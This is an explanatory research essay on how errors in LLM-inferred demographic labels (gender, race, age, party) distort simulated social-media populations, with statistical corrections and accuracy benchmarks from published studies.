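A classifier is rarely equally accurate for every group. Suppose that on the platform with 30% women, it correctly labels 86% of the men but only 36% of the women. Its overall accuracy is still 71%, but it labels 20.6% of users as women, instead of the 41.6% it would if it were 71% accurate for both groups. A researcher therefore can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether the inferred share of women is too high or too low.

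The errors can also cancel in the overall gender split. If the classifier mislabels 145 women as men and 145 men as women, its accuracy is again 71%, and it labels the correct share, 30%, as women. The gap in support still shrinks, from 20 points to about 6. So a simulated population can match the platform's real gender split while many individual labels are wrong.

Language models often favor certain categories when they infer demographics. *DAIQ* (2025) reports that models inferring demographics from people's questions treat male and White as defaults and justify labels such as female or Black with stereotypes. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B mostly predicted "White" unless users stated their race. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), models inferring authors' demographics from their posts did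 little better than guessing from category frequencies alone.

Wrong labels can leave a minority severely underrepresented. One tool that Pipal and colleagues tested, which uses only surnames, labelled 82% of Black voters as White. Black voters were 25% of the sample, but the tool labelled only 5.5% of the sample as Black. A simulator that used those labels would have few Black agents, and reweighting would give those few much more weight.

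A model may also decline to give a label. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy on the voters it labelled, 89.3%, but it labelled only half of all the voters. It answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were too young on average. The real difference in average age between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues knew every voter's real race, so they could attribute 4.4 of those 6.0 years to the voters Haiku left out and the rest to wrong labels. A simulator that drops users whose demographics it can't infer risks skewing its population in the same way.

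### When the opinion produces the label

So far the errors have been unrelated to opinions. Suppose instead that the classifier tends to label supporters of the policy as women and opponents as men. It correctly labels 90% of the women who support the policy but only 42.5% of the women who oppose it. Among men, it correctly labels 90% of the opponents but only 42.5% of the supporters.

The classifier still labels 71% of the women and 71% of the men correctly, and it still labels 41.6% of people as women, so its accuracy scores are the same in both cases. But 77.6% of the inferred women now support the policy, against 23.5% of the inferred men. That gap is 54 points, compared with 7 before and 20 in reality.

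*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from lending. A bank approves every application from a rich neighbourhood and none from a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B the reverse, so the bank approves 70% of A and 30% of B. An analyst who doesn't know applicants' groups assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B. The analyst then measures an approval gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40, because the neighbourhood determines both the label and the outcome.

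In a social media simulation, the same posts can determine both an agent's demographic labels and its attitudes. Suppose a user writes several posts in favour of an equal-pay law. The labelling model infers from them that the user is a left-leaning woman, and the simulator uses them to set the agent's starting attitude. The researcher then reports that left-leaning women in the simulation support equal pay. That may be true of real left-leaning women, but the simulation isn't evidence for it, because the model used support for equal pay to assign the label. Inferred party and ideology are the most prone to this problem, since people reveal their politics mainly by stating opinions on the issues that researchers want to study.

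Language models infer users' demographics from stereotyped topics. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or personal traits. They used small classifiers on the internal states of three language models, along with the models' answers, to identify the demographic group each model associated with the user. When users gave no demographic information, all three models inferred it from stereotypes, particularly for gender and race. Stereotyped topics also led all three to contradict the gender users had stated at the start, for example when a man asked about clothing design.

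The conversations were scripted and the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in real posts is uncertain. But in a simulation, the same tendency would affect both the labels and the agents' behavior. If the model that labels the users and the model that plays them share a stereotype, the first will assign a label that matches the user's opinion, and the second will behave as that label predicts.

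Circularity, where the labels depend on the opinion being measured, widens the measured gap between women and men, while ordinary errors narrow it, so the two can offset each other. If the classifier correctly labels 76% of the women who support the policy and 63.5% of the women who oppose it, with these rates reversed for men, the measured gap is about 20 points, which is correct even though 29% of the labels are wrong. A simulated gap that matches a real survey is therefore not enough to show that the labels are sound.

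### Inverting the confusion matrix

Researchers can correct some of these effects, but many don't. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023) reviews communication research that used automated classifiers and finds that scholars largely ignored the bias. The available corrections fix a total or a gap but not the individual labels, so they can't be used to identify the 203 men among the inferred women. A simulator could use the corrected figures as targets, for instance for the number of female agents or the starting gap between the groups.

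The simplest correction uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true category gets each label. Let t be the share of women whom the classifier labels as women, and f the share of men whom it labels as women. Then

real share of women = (inferred share − f) / (t − f)

On the example platform this gives (0.416 − 0.29) / (0.71 − 0.29) = 0.30, the correct share of women. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls the method "adjusted classify and count". The same method recovers how many women and men support the policy. If W women and M men support it, then 0.71W + 0.29M must equal the 209 supporters among the inferred women, and 0.29W + 0.71M must equal the 251 among the inferred men. Solving the two equations gives 180 women (60% of women) and 280 men (40% of men).

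The correction works only if the classifier's error rates hold for the users it labels. Berry and colleagues require that, within each group, the features the classifier uses be distributed as they were in the test data. If the true share of women is 30% and the classifier is right only 65% of the time on the platform, it reports 44% women, and a correction that assumes 71% accuracy gives 36%. The correction would be risky for S³ because its gender predictor was tested on different people from the ones it labelled.

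The correction also recovers the opinions only if the labelling errors don't depend on opinion. In the example where the classifier favours labelling supporters as women, the corrected estimate is 451 supporters among 300 women, which is clearly impossible. In the milder case, the uncorrected gap was about right, but the correction produces 84% support among women and 30% among men, a gap of 54 points, with no such obvious sign of error.

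The correction also increases the variance of the estimated share, by a factor of 1/(t − f)² for two groups. This factor is 2.8 at 80% accuracy and 5.7 at 71%, so at 71% accuracy a researcher would need nearly six times as many users for the same precision.

To correct ties, Berry and colleagues use a larger matrix that covers pairs of people. With 20% of labels wrong, it removed almost all the bias in homophily, leaving an average error of 0.005 with a spread of about 0.14. With 30% wrong, close to the rate of S³'s predictor, the correction added so much noise that the uncorrected share of ties within groups was closer to the truth.

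This method assumes that errors at the two ends of a tie are independent, but neighbours in a network often share traits that a classifier misses. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a name such as Leslie. A classifier might read it as female because most Leslies are women, even in a community where most are men. The errors then cluster in that community.

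One study simulated networks of 4,000 people and trained a model on the known groups of a fifth of them. A model that used only each person's own characteristics understated homophily by 10% to 20%. Adding each person's number of ties reduced the error to about 3%, and predicting a person's group separately for each tie, using information about the contact, reduced it to about 1%. The most accurate classifier for individuals was therefore not necessarily the best for measuring homophily.

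### Keeping probabilities instead of labels

Most classifiers can give a probability instead of a yes or no. A researcher can then count a user with a 70% chance of being a woman as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man. Similarly, a simulator could run that agent as a woman in seven runs out of ten. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the users with a score of 0.7 really are women, they add up to the right number of women. On the example platform, each of the 416 inferred women counts as 0.512 of a woman and each inferred man as 0.149, for a total of 300 women.

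However, weighting by probabilities narrows the gap in support from 7 points with hard labels to 3, with 48.1% of women and 45.1% of men supporting the policy. Pipal and colleagues found the same pattern in North Carolina, where this weighting understated the difference in Democratic registration by 58% to 81%, more than most of the hard labels did.

According to Chen, Kallus and colleagues, the result is unbiased only if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same classifier score. The example platform doesn't meet this condition, because 60% of the women and 40% of the men support the policy whatever their score. Women whom the classifier scores low therefore raise the average support calculated for men.

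McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, replaced that condition with a more plausible one. They start from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the standard American method, which combines a person's surname and address with census tables to estimate the probability that they belong to each race. Their model, BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. For example, two Black voters in one county should be equally likely to register as Democrats whether their name is Washington or Smith. Under this assumption, differences in registration between people with different surnames can be used to estimate the difference between races.

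In North Carolina's voter file, the real gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 points. BIRDiE gave an estimate of 48.5 points, while the most common method based on the same probabilities gave 24.1. In a later test by Pipal and colleagues, BIRDiE came within 3 points of the real gap with all three sets of probabilities, although some versions with separate estimates for each county were off by up to 12 points.

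Posts usually don't meet the condition this method requires. A surname is a good clue because it adds little information about a person's politics once race and place are known. Posts about abortion or taxes reveal a lot about the author's politics that gender doesn't explain. The method therefore suits simulators that infer demographics from names, but not those that infer demographics and opinions from the same posts.

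### Asking a small sample

The most dependable correction is to find out the true attributes of some of the users. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a method called Predict-Then-Debias, which can be written as

corrected estimate = estimate from inferred labels + (estimate from true labels − estimate from inferred labels, both in the small sample)

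Suppose a researcher asks 1,500 randomly chosen users for their gender. In this sample, the gender gap is 21 points with true genders and 8 with inferred ones, so the inferred labels understate it by 13 points. Among the other users, the gap with inferred labels is 7 points. Adding the 13 points gives a corrected gap of 20. The larger group of other users makes the estimate more precise.

The method makes no assumption about the classifier's quality. Errors can differ by group or depend on opinion, because their effect is measured directly in the sample. A tuning step gives poor predictions less weight, so in large samples the confidence intervals are no wider than those from the true labels alone. Kluger and colleagues tested the method on house prices, with night-time lighting and road density predicted from satellite images for 38,500 places and measured for 1,500. Over 10,000 repetitions,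 the estimate from predictions alone was consistently too high, the estimate from the 1,500 places alone varied widely, and the combined estimate was close to unbiased and varied less.

The method does require a properly drawn sample. A related technique in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) stays valid even with arbitrarily biased labels, if the researcher knows each case's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the classifier must not have learned from the same cases, or its errors will look smaller than they are. A survey of social media users can easily fail to meet the first requirement, because people who answer a stranger's question about their age or income may differ from those who don't.

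*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels for each case when no true labels are available, but this requires stronger assumptions about how the labels' errors are related. Labels from several language models would suit this method only if the models seldom make the same mistakes.

*Econometric Inference with Machine-Learned Proxies* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of reporting the range of answers that the data allow. On the example platform, a researcher who knew only that the classifier's accuracy was between 65% and 75% could conclude that women make up between 22% and 33% of users.

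## How accurately demographics can be inferred from posts and profiles

To correct for wrong labels, researchers need to know how often the labels are wrong, which they can measure only on users whose real attributes are on record. Such users are scarce. Some are survey panel members who shared their account names, some appear in voter files, and some state their age or sex on the platform. Each source overrepresents certain kinds of people, so accuracy measured on these users may not hold for everyone else.

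Most of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better, but no model can infer a fact that a user's posts and profile give no hint of.

### Names, faces and three posts

Before language models, researchers mostly inferred demographics from names and faces. *Whom Should We Sense in "Social Sensing"* (2015) looked up Twitter users' first names in a dictionary, which gave mostly correct genders but left many users without one. It also ran profile pictures through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, and checked the age estimates against about a dozen friends of the researchers. *#greysanatomy vs. #yankees* (2016) used Face++ on New Yorkers, but only on active accounts with at least ten tweets and a detectable face. *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (2017) discarded about 70% of its collected users because Face++ detected no face in the profile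 picture or gave a low-confidence result.

In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much each part of a profile helps a language model infer demographics. They collected 263 American X profiles and asked GPT-5 to choose among six age bands, two genders and five racial categories for each. They first gave it the username and display name, then added more information in stages.

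| Information given to the model | Age | Gender | Race | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| Plus self-description | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| Plus one post | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| Plus two more posts | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Plus profile picture (GPT-4o) | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

Names reveal gender almost completely but hardly anything about age. Most wrong age guesses were only one band off, and with all the information, 90% of guesses were within one band of the truth. GPT-5 was also more accurate than M3, a 2019 classifier that uses names, self-descriptions and pictures. With the same inputs and three age bands, GPT-5 got age right 66% of the time and M3 51%.

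These users were easy to classify, though. Yang and colleagues searched for people who had posted about their own birthdays and replaced anyone whose age, gender or race was unclear. Their annotators also judged race mainly from selfies. With the profile picture added, the model had much the same evidence as the annotators, so the 85% for race partly reflects agreement about how someone looks.

### What an accuracy score can hide

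*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* tested whether three language models could infer nine attributes of Twitter users from the text of a post alone, with no name, picture or self-description. The 1,000 users belonged to a YouGov survey panel and had reported these attributes themselves. Claude was the only model that answered often enough to score, and it got race right 79% of the time.

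That is close to the 80% in the GPT-5 test, but a program that ignored the post and always answered "White" would do just as well, because 78.7% of the panel is White. Such a program's score, called the majority-class baseline, equals the share of people in the largest category. Recall by group, the share of each group's members whom the model labels correctly, shows what happened.

| True race | Share of panel | Claude's recall | Always answering "White" |
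|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78.7% | 96% | 100% |
| Black | 8.6% | 17% | 0% |
| Hispanic | 5.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Mixed, Asian, other | 7.5% | 0–3% | 0% |

Claude correctly identified nearly all the White authors but hardly any of the others. Its average recall across the six groups, weighted equally, was about 23%, compared with 17% for a program that always answers "White".

Low recall means that a simulator using these labels would have far too few Black agents. Precision, the share of people given a label who really belong to the group, could also be low. In a panel of 1,000 with these rates, Claude would correctly identify about 15 of the 86 Black authors and give about 31 White authors some other label. If it labelled half of those 31 as Black, around half of the "Black" agents would come from White users.

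A single number can take the baseline into account:

mistakes avoided = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This measure gives the share of mistakes the model avoids, out of those made by a program that always guesses the largest group. The table applies it to both tests and to pyethnicity, a classifier that reads full names, which Pipal and colleagues ran on their North Carolina voters. They sampled White, Black and Hispanic voters in equal numbers, so the program's accuracy, which is the baseline, is low there. The baselines for that sample and for the X profiles are calculated from the make-up of each sample.

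| Test | Attribute | Accuracy | Baseline | Mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One post (Claude) | Race | 79% | 79% | 0% |
| One post (Claude) | Ideology | 35% | 31% | 6% |
| One post (Claude) | Gender | 69% | 54% | 33% |
| Names, self-description, three posts (GPT-5) | Age | 52% | 24% | 37% |
| Names, self-description, three posts (GPT-5) | Race | 80% | 34% | 70% |
| Names, self-description, three posts (GPT-5) | Gender | 97% | 56% | 93% |
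| Full name (pyethnicity) | Race | 79% | 28% | 70% |

The three race scores are almost identical, but only two reflect real skill, because the third comes from a model that learned nothing useful from the post. Claude did no better than the baseline on the panel's other six attributes (age, party, education, income, marital status and religiosity).

Researchers often report accuracy without giving the baseline, which is the score from always guessing the most common category. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* tested GPT-4o and o3 on 1,384 people who had reported their demographics in a 2018 survey. The models were given usernames and looked up the accounts themselves. All but one of the accuracy scores were over 50%, which the paper calls substantially above random chance, since most of the tasks had three or four categories. But the category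 "adult" ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so answering "adult" every time would almost certainly score over 50%. The researchers had also merged three of the survey's five social classes into "middle class" and three of its five political positions into "moderate", so those baselines are probably high too.

GPT-4o identified the politics of conservatives significantly less often than those of liberals or moderates, and o3 was better at recognising men than women. A simulator that relied on GPT-4o's labels would miss some conservatives.

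### One post or a whole history

Claude's poor results on the YouGov panel came from single posts, and models do much better with more text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this improvement for party affiliation in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They used 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had declared themselves Democrats or Republicans, and 1,992 Reddit users whom they labelled by their activity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They removed comments from those two forums, so the model had to judge from what people wrote elsewhere.

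GPT-4o guessed a user's party from one text at a time and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the guesses for each user, keeping only the texts with the highest confidence. The scores are F1 averaged over the two parties, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| | One text | One user, non-political texts | One user, political texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.647 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
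| Reddit | 0.624 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

Texts with the lowest confidence rating gave results no better than chance, while those with the highest scored above 0.8. Texts about sports, music, fashion and film revealed less about the writer's political party than texts about religion, science or health. On Debate.org, using only the texts about religion gave a score of 0.742.

But every person in the test was a partisan, and the model had to choose one of two parties. In the YouGov panel, 43.8% are Democrats, 22.4% are Republicans and the other 33.8% are neither. Suppose a two-way classifier labels 80% of the partisans correctly and splits everyone else evenly between the two parties. It would label 53% of the panel correctly, and it would report 56% Democrats and 44% Republicans, almost double the actual share of Republicans. The Reddit users had also earned approval for their comments in a partisan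 forum, so their party is probably easier to infer than that of someone who votes Republican and posts about gardening.

Finer political measures look even weaker. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) scored users' ideology from their posts in three ways: a language model's judgement, a dictionary of partisan phrases, and the politicians people mention. The language model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the dictionary's, across 1,096 users, and 0.09 with the scores based on mentions of politicians. Without self-reports, nobody can tell which method is wrong, but at most one of them can be measuring ideology well.

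Age and sex are easier to infer from a long comment history. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods using GPT-4o on 208 Reddit users who displayed their age and sex beside their usernames. The users averaged 450 comments each, and the researchers deleted comments that stated age or sex outright. On the 143 users whom all three methods could handle, giving the model the whole history at once was correct 94.8% of the time, while the two more elaborate methods scored 85.3% and 82.2%. The scoring was lenient about age, accepting close guesses and any range that included the right age.

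The researchers also tested the methods on an artificial dataset of eight attributes, including income, education and occupation, where all three scored between 86% and 89%. A model wrote the dataset's posts to fit a profile, so they probably contain more clues than real posts do.

### Declining to answer

A model that may answer "unknown" can raise its accuracy by labelling only the easy cases. Pipal and colleagues separate coverage (the share of people given a label), conditional accuracy (the share of those labels that are right) and total accuracy (the product of the two). Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled about half of their voters with a conditional accuracy of 89.3%, which gave it a total accuracy of 45.1%, the lowest of any tool they tested on race. On the same voters, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, so Haiku's high conditional accuracy came from which names it labelled rather than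 from better inference.

The trade-off between coverage and accuracy is sharper for Chinese names written in Latin letters, many of which both men and women use. Haiku gave a gender for only 8.2% of 10,000 such names, and it labelled 10.4% of the mostly female names as female. Genderize.io, a service that counts how often each first name belongs to men and to women, labelled 61.6% of them as female. But Haiku's female labels were right 91.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for Genderize.io.

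Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, kept a label for a Twitter author only if two small language models agreed on it, and otherwise recorded "unknown". The author's gender was unknown for 13.6% of posts, political leaning for 36.6% and minority status for 48.4%. They labelled 5.0% of posts as written by minority authors and 46.6% as written by non-minority authors. Dropping the unknowns gives a minority share of 9.7%, and counting them all as non-minority gives 5.0%. Even if every label the models agreed on is correct, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 53%.

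The political labels are more worrying for simulating a debate. The two models labelled 43.4% of the posts as written by someone on the right and 17.9% by someone on the left, but only 2.2% by someone on the centre-left or centre-right, and none by someone in the centre. In the YouGov panel, 31% place themselves in the centre and 38% just to the left or right of it. The samples are different, but most moderates were probably labelled "unknown", because their posts contain fewer political clues or because two models seldom agree on a middling label. If a researcher dropped the unknowns, about 97% of the agents would start at one of the two ends, and the simulated network could look polarised because of the labelling.

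Models also differ in how readily they answer. Claude answered for 75% to 99% of the YouGov posts, depending on the attribute, while GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused for 76% to 99%. In *DAIQ*, telling models to abstain sharply reduced how often they answered, though they still inferred education, especially high education.

### Answering without evidence

A model that doesn't abstain may label people based on almost no information. For the web-browsing study, the researchers also created 48 dummy X accounts, and X suspended 21 of them. Every model tested still gave demographics for the suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture were visible. The models were about as accurate on gender and politics for these accounts as for the live ones, which suggests that they relied on names and pictures for the live accounts too, though a test with so few accounts could easily miss a moderate difference.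 Even when the inference is correct, inferring someone's politics from their name relies on a stereotype.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested how models label people when a text contains no evidence about their demographics. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, such as someone joining a choir, and gave some of these people the names of celebrities. The models had to label occupation, age and country, or answer "cannot determine", which was always the correct answer. One of the three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, assigned the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the person had the celebrity's name than when the name was invented. The effect appeared only with names that the model recognised, so it would not affect most social media users. It might affect politicians, journalists and fan accounts, which often have many followers.

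An instruction can make this worse. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised the rate by 12.4 points, and warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised it by 8.7. A simulator that requires a value for every persona field could put similar pressure on the model. Replacing names with a placeholder removed the effect but made gender labels somewhat less accurate, since a name is often the best clue to gender.

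### Quiet users

Most people on a platform write little, and the accuracy of demographic inference is hardest to test on them. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) draws on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Of its 2.44 million users, 105,376 (about 4%) had stated both their age and gender in a post. That group excludes the 1.72 million who only comment. Among users who both post and comment, those who gave their age and gender were slightly more active than the rest. Tests that rely on such statements therefore measure accuracy on more active users.

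Khan and colleagues' results suggest that inference works badly with little text. Their method cited about 3% of a typical user's history as evidence. Given only those comments, the model inferred age and sex correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it was given the same number of comments picked at random. Guessing sex alone would do better than 7.5%, so the model presumably gave no answer in most cases. A user who has written only a few comments is more like the random sample. By contrast, one of the methods failed on 64 of the 208 users, mostly those with the longest histories.

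Quiet users are therefore the most likely to be dropped when a model abstains, or given a default label when it doesn't. For example, Claude labelled nearly every author White when it saw only single posts. Losing quiet users matters more if a simulation is meant to show how attitudes change than if it only has to reproduce what people post, because quiet users still read and make up much of the audience. The problem is probably serious for the Rednote users in SocioVerse, who have so few posts each.

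### Which attributes are good enough

Estimates of population totals can be accurate even when many labels are wrong, if the researcher can correct for the errors. Subgroup comparisons require high recall and precision in every group, and any remaining errors must be unrelated to the opinions under study.

| Attribute | Population totals | Subgroup comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, from names and profiles | Yes | Yes, for men and women with names the model knows |
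| Gender, from a single post | Only after correction | No |
| Age | In broad bands, after correction | Only young against old |
| Race, from American names and addresses | Yes, with a suitable method | Yes, with a suitable method |
| Race, from posts alone | No | No |
| Party | No, unless the labels include independents | Only between committed partisans with long histories |
| Ideology, education, income, marital status, religiosity | No | No |

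Gender is the trait inferred most accurately. If two groups are the same size and 97% of each is labelled correctly, the measured gap in opinion between them is 94% of the real gap. At the 69% accuracy that Claude reached from one post, it is 38%. But an earlier survey of 19,924 scholars, cited by Pipal and colleagues, found that the best name-based tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women and that every tool mislabelled all 139 nonbinary respondents.

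Suitable methods for race, such as BIRDiE, help only where a census records race by surname and place. Party labels also risk circularity because they often come from the same posts as the opinions.

The assessment for education and income applies to ordinary posts. A user who mentions a law degree has revealed their education, but most users give no such detail, and simulators need a value for everyone.

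Inferring several attributes correctly at once is harder than inferring any one of them. GPT-5 got age, gender and race all right for only 41% of users when given their names, self-descriptions and three posts, although it was 97% accurate on gender and 80% on race. The personas in SocioVerse's election simulation have twelve attributes. If each were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only 28% of the agents would have a fully correct persona.

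## Whether demographic labels make a model answer like the people it portrays

Even if every persona listed a user's true age, gender, race and party, the language model would still have to turn "woman, 58, rural Ohio, Republican" into the opinions that such people hold. Researchers mostly test this step on surveys instead of social media, because a survey records both a person's demographics and their opinions. They write a real respondent's demographics into a persona, ask the model the same questions, and compare the two sets of answers. The labels come from the respondents themselves, so a mismatch means either that the labels carry too little information or that the model uses them badly.

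### Silicon samples

The idea took hold with *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. People then usually described bias as a single property of a whole model, for example by calling the model sexist. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3's biases were fine-grained and varied with the demographic description in the prompt. If so, the right description might bring out the views of a particular group.

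*Out of One, Many* defines algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model match those in real groups of people. It sets four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the background in the prompt from an answer. The answer should follow naturally from that background in tone and content. The fourth criterion, which matters most for a simulated network, is that the links between attitudes, demographics and behaviour across many answers should match those in human data.

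Argyle and colleagues tested this with the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. For each respondent in 2012, 2016 and 2020, they wrote a short backstory and had GPT-3 answer as that person, creating a "silicon subject". The correlation between simulated and real votes was between 0.90 and 0.94 in all three elections.

However, the backstories included the person's party and ideology, which nearly determine how people vote in the United States. Among independents, for whom the model had to rely on the other details in the backstory, the match was weak. The most impressive result therefore depends on party labels, which classifiers infer well only for committed partisans.

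### Right on average, too uniform within groups

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT take on the personas of ANES respondents and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings came close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less than people's did and exaggerated the differences between partisans. Estimates of how much each characteristic shifts a person's ratings also often differed significantly from those based on real answers. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and so did running the same prompt three months later.

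Opinions can become both less varied and more partisan, because they can cluster within each party while the parties move apart. The next table shows this with invented ratings of the Republican Party, assuming equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and bell-shaped distributions.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Republicans | 70 | 75 |
| Average rating, Democrats | 30 | 25 |
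| Standard deviation within each party | 25 | 8 |
| Average rating, everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation, everyone | 32 | 26 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 39% | 91% |
| Democrats who give a rating above 50 | 21% | 0.1% |

The simulated people would satisfy a pollster who wanted only the overall average, but not a researcher studying how attitudes spread. A fifth of the real Democrats feel warmly toward the other party and could plausibly pass arguments between the parties, but almost none of the simulated Democrats feel that way.

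In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) measured this loss of variety against real respondents. They used three online surveys, two American and one South Korean, in which 1,571 people rated the accuracy of false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said whether they would share them. They then gave several language models each person's demographics, attitudes, media habits and circle of discussion partners, and had them rate the same claims.

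A regression on those profiles explained between 4% and 23% of the variance in people's answers, and between 58% and 87% of the variance in the simulated ones. Some of this difference is probably an artefact, because Choi and colleagues averaged answers across all the models before fitting the regression, which removes random variation that the human answers still contain. But the gap is so large that averaging is unlikely to explain all of it.

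The correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was also higher in the simulations (0.74 to 0.96) than among people (0.34 to 0.61). People sometimes share things they doubt, for amusement or to signal which side they are on, so agents that share only what they believe would misrepresent how a rumour spreads.

Information about a person's contacts helped predict human answers but made little or no difference to predictions of simulated ones. Describing an agent's friends in its persona will therefore probably have little effect. Posts that the agent reads during the simulation may have more influence, but a one-off survey can't show this.

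### How much information a label carries

Models can't recover information that a label doesn't contain. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much information the labels held before testing any model. They took ten datasets in which people had rated texts, for instance for toxicity or politeness, and calculated the share of the variance in ratings that the raters' characteristics explained. For comparison, they ran a similar regression on the 2012 presidential vote in the ANES.

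| Judgement | Known characteristics | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of an email | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Toxicity of a tweet | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% |
| Irony in a reply | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity of an online comment | Demographics, attitudes, habits | 10.6% |
| Presidential vote in 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, habits | 71.9% |

Hu and Collier give a range of 1.4% to 10.6% for the ten datasets, but one dataset in their results is lower, at 0.5%. In it, volunteers from 87 countries judged whether actions were socially acceptable.

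Part of the difference between the vote and the ratings comes from the inputs. The election regression used people's political attitudes and habits as well as their age and gender, and some of those attitudes are almost equivalent to a vote. But the data on online comments also included raters' demographics, attitudes and habits, and these explained only 10.6% of the variance in the ratings.

Part of the difference also comes from how the variance is counted. Some comments are nastier than others whoever reads them, so differences between texts produce much of the variance in ratings. The vote has no such component, because every ANES respondent answers the same question. If we use Hu and Collier's figures to remove the variation between texts, personal characteristics explain between 1% and 15% of what remains, which is a fairer comparison but still far below 72%.

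Most of the gap must therefore come from the outcome being predicted. American voting has become highly predictable from party loyalty, but people who share a party, age and race can easily disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Political questions also vary in how predictable they are. With one set of persona characteristics, the regression explained 66% of the variance in whether ANES respondents approved of the president's handling of the economy, 48% for views on government spending, 24% for adoption by gay couples and 22% for immigration checks.

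Hu and Collier gave language models the characteristics of 600 ANES respondents and had the models answer 21 questions. The more a question depended on personal characteristics, the better the models predicted the answers, and one of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a linear regression could explain. When the characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in people's answers, the models' predictions often explained none of it.

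When a label explains 10% of the variance, the spread of views among people who share it is 95% as wide as in the whole population, compared with 53% when the label explains 72%. A realistic simulation of an argument about a film or a bypass should therefore show only faint differences between demographic groups, with most of the disagreement inside them. If the simulated young and old disagree sharply on such a topic, the split is probably an artifact of the model.

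The personas in Gao and colleagues' S³ have no political label, which weakens the case that they answer like the people they portray. Most of Hu and Collier's data came from the United States, and it is unknown whether knowing a Chinese user's gender, age and occupation helps much in predicting their view of nuclear wastewater.

Outside politics, a label can be almost useless for predicting answers. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, gave four language models partial profiles from eleven public datasets and had them predict missing answers. The models were 74% to 84% accurate on multiple-choice questions from the ANES, but only 21% to 23% accurate on a survey of 3,025 employees, where random guessing among the five options would give 20%.

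In the employee survey, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B predicted job satisfaction correctly 33.5% of the time, but stress only 16.7% of the time. Nearly 60% of the employees had reported the lowest level of stress, so always giving that answer would have been correct nearly 60% of the time. The model instead spread its answers over the higher levels. The age, job level and education in the profiles gave little information about stress, and the model relied on an assumption about office life that didn't fit these employees.

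### A persona against no persona

The simplest way to test a label is to compare the model's answers with and without it. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and its American respondents. Each persona included up to eight true facts about a respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. In the control condition, the model answered the same questions with no persona, so it was guessing what an unspecified person would say.

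| | Random guessing | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 27.3% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.3% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

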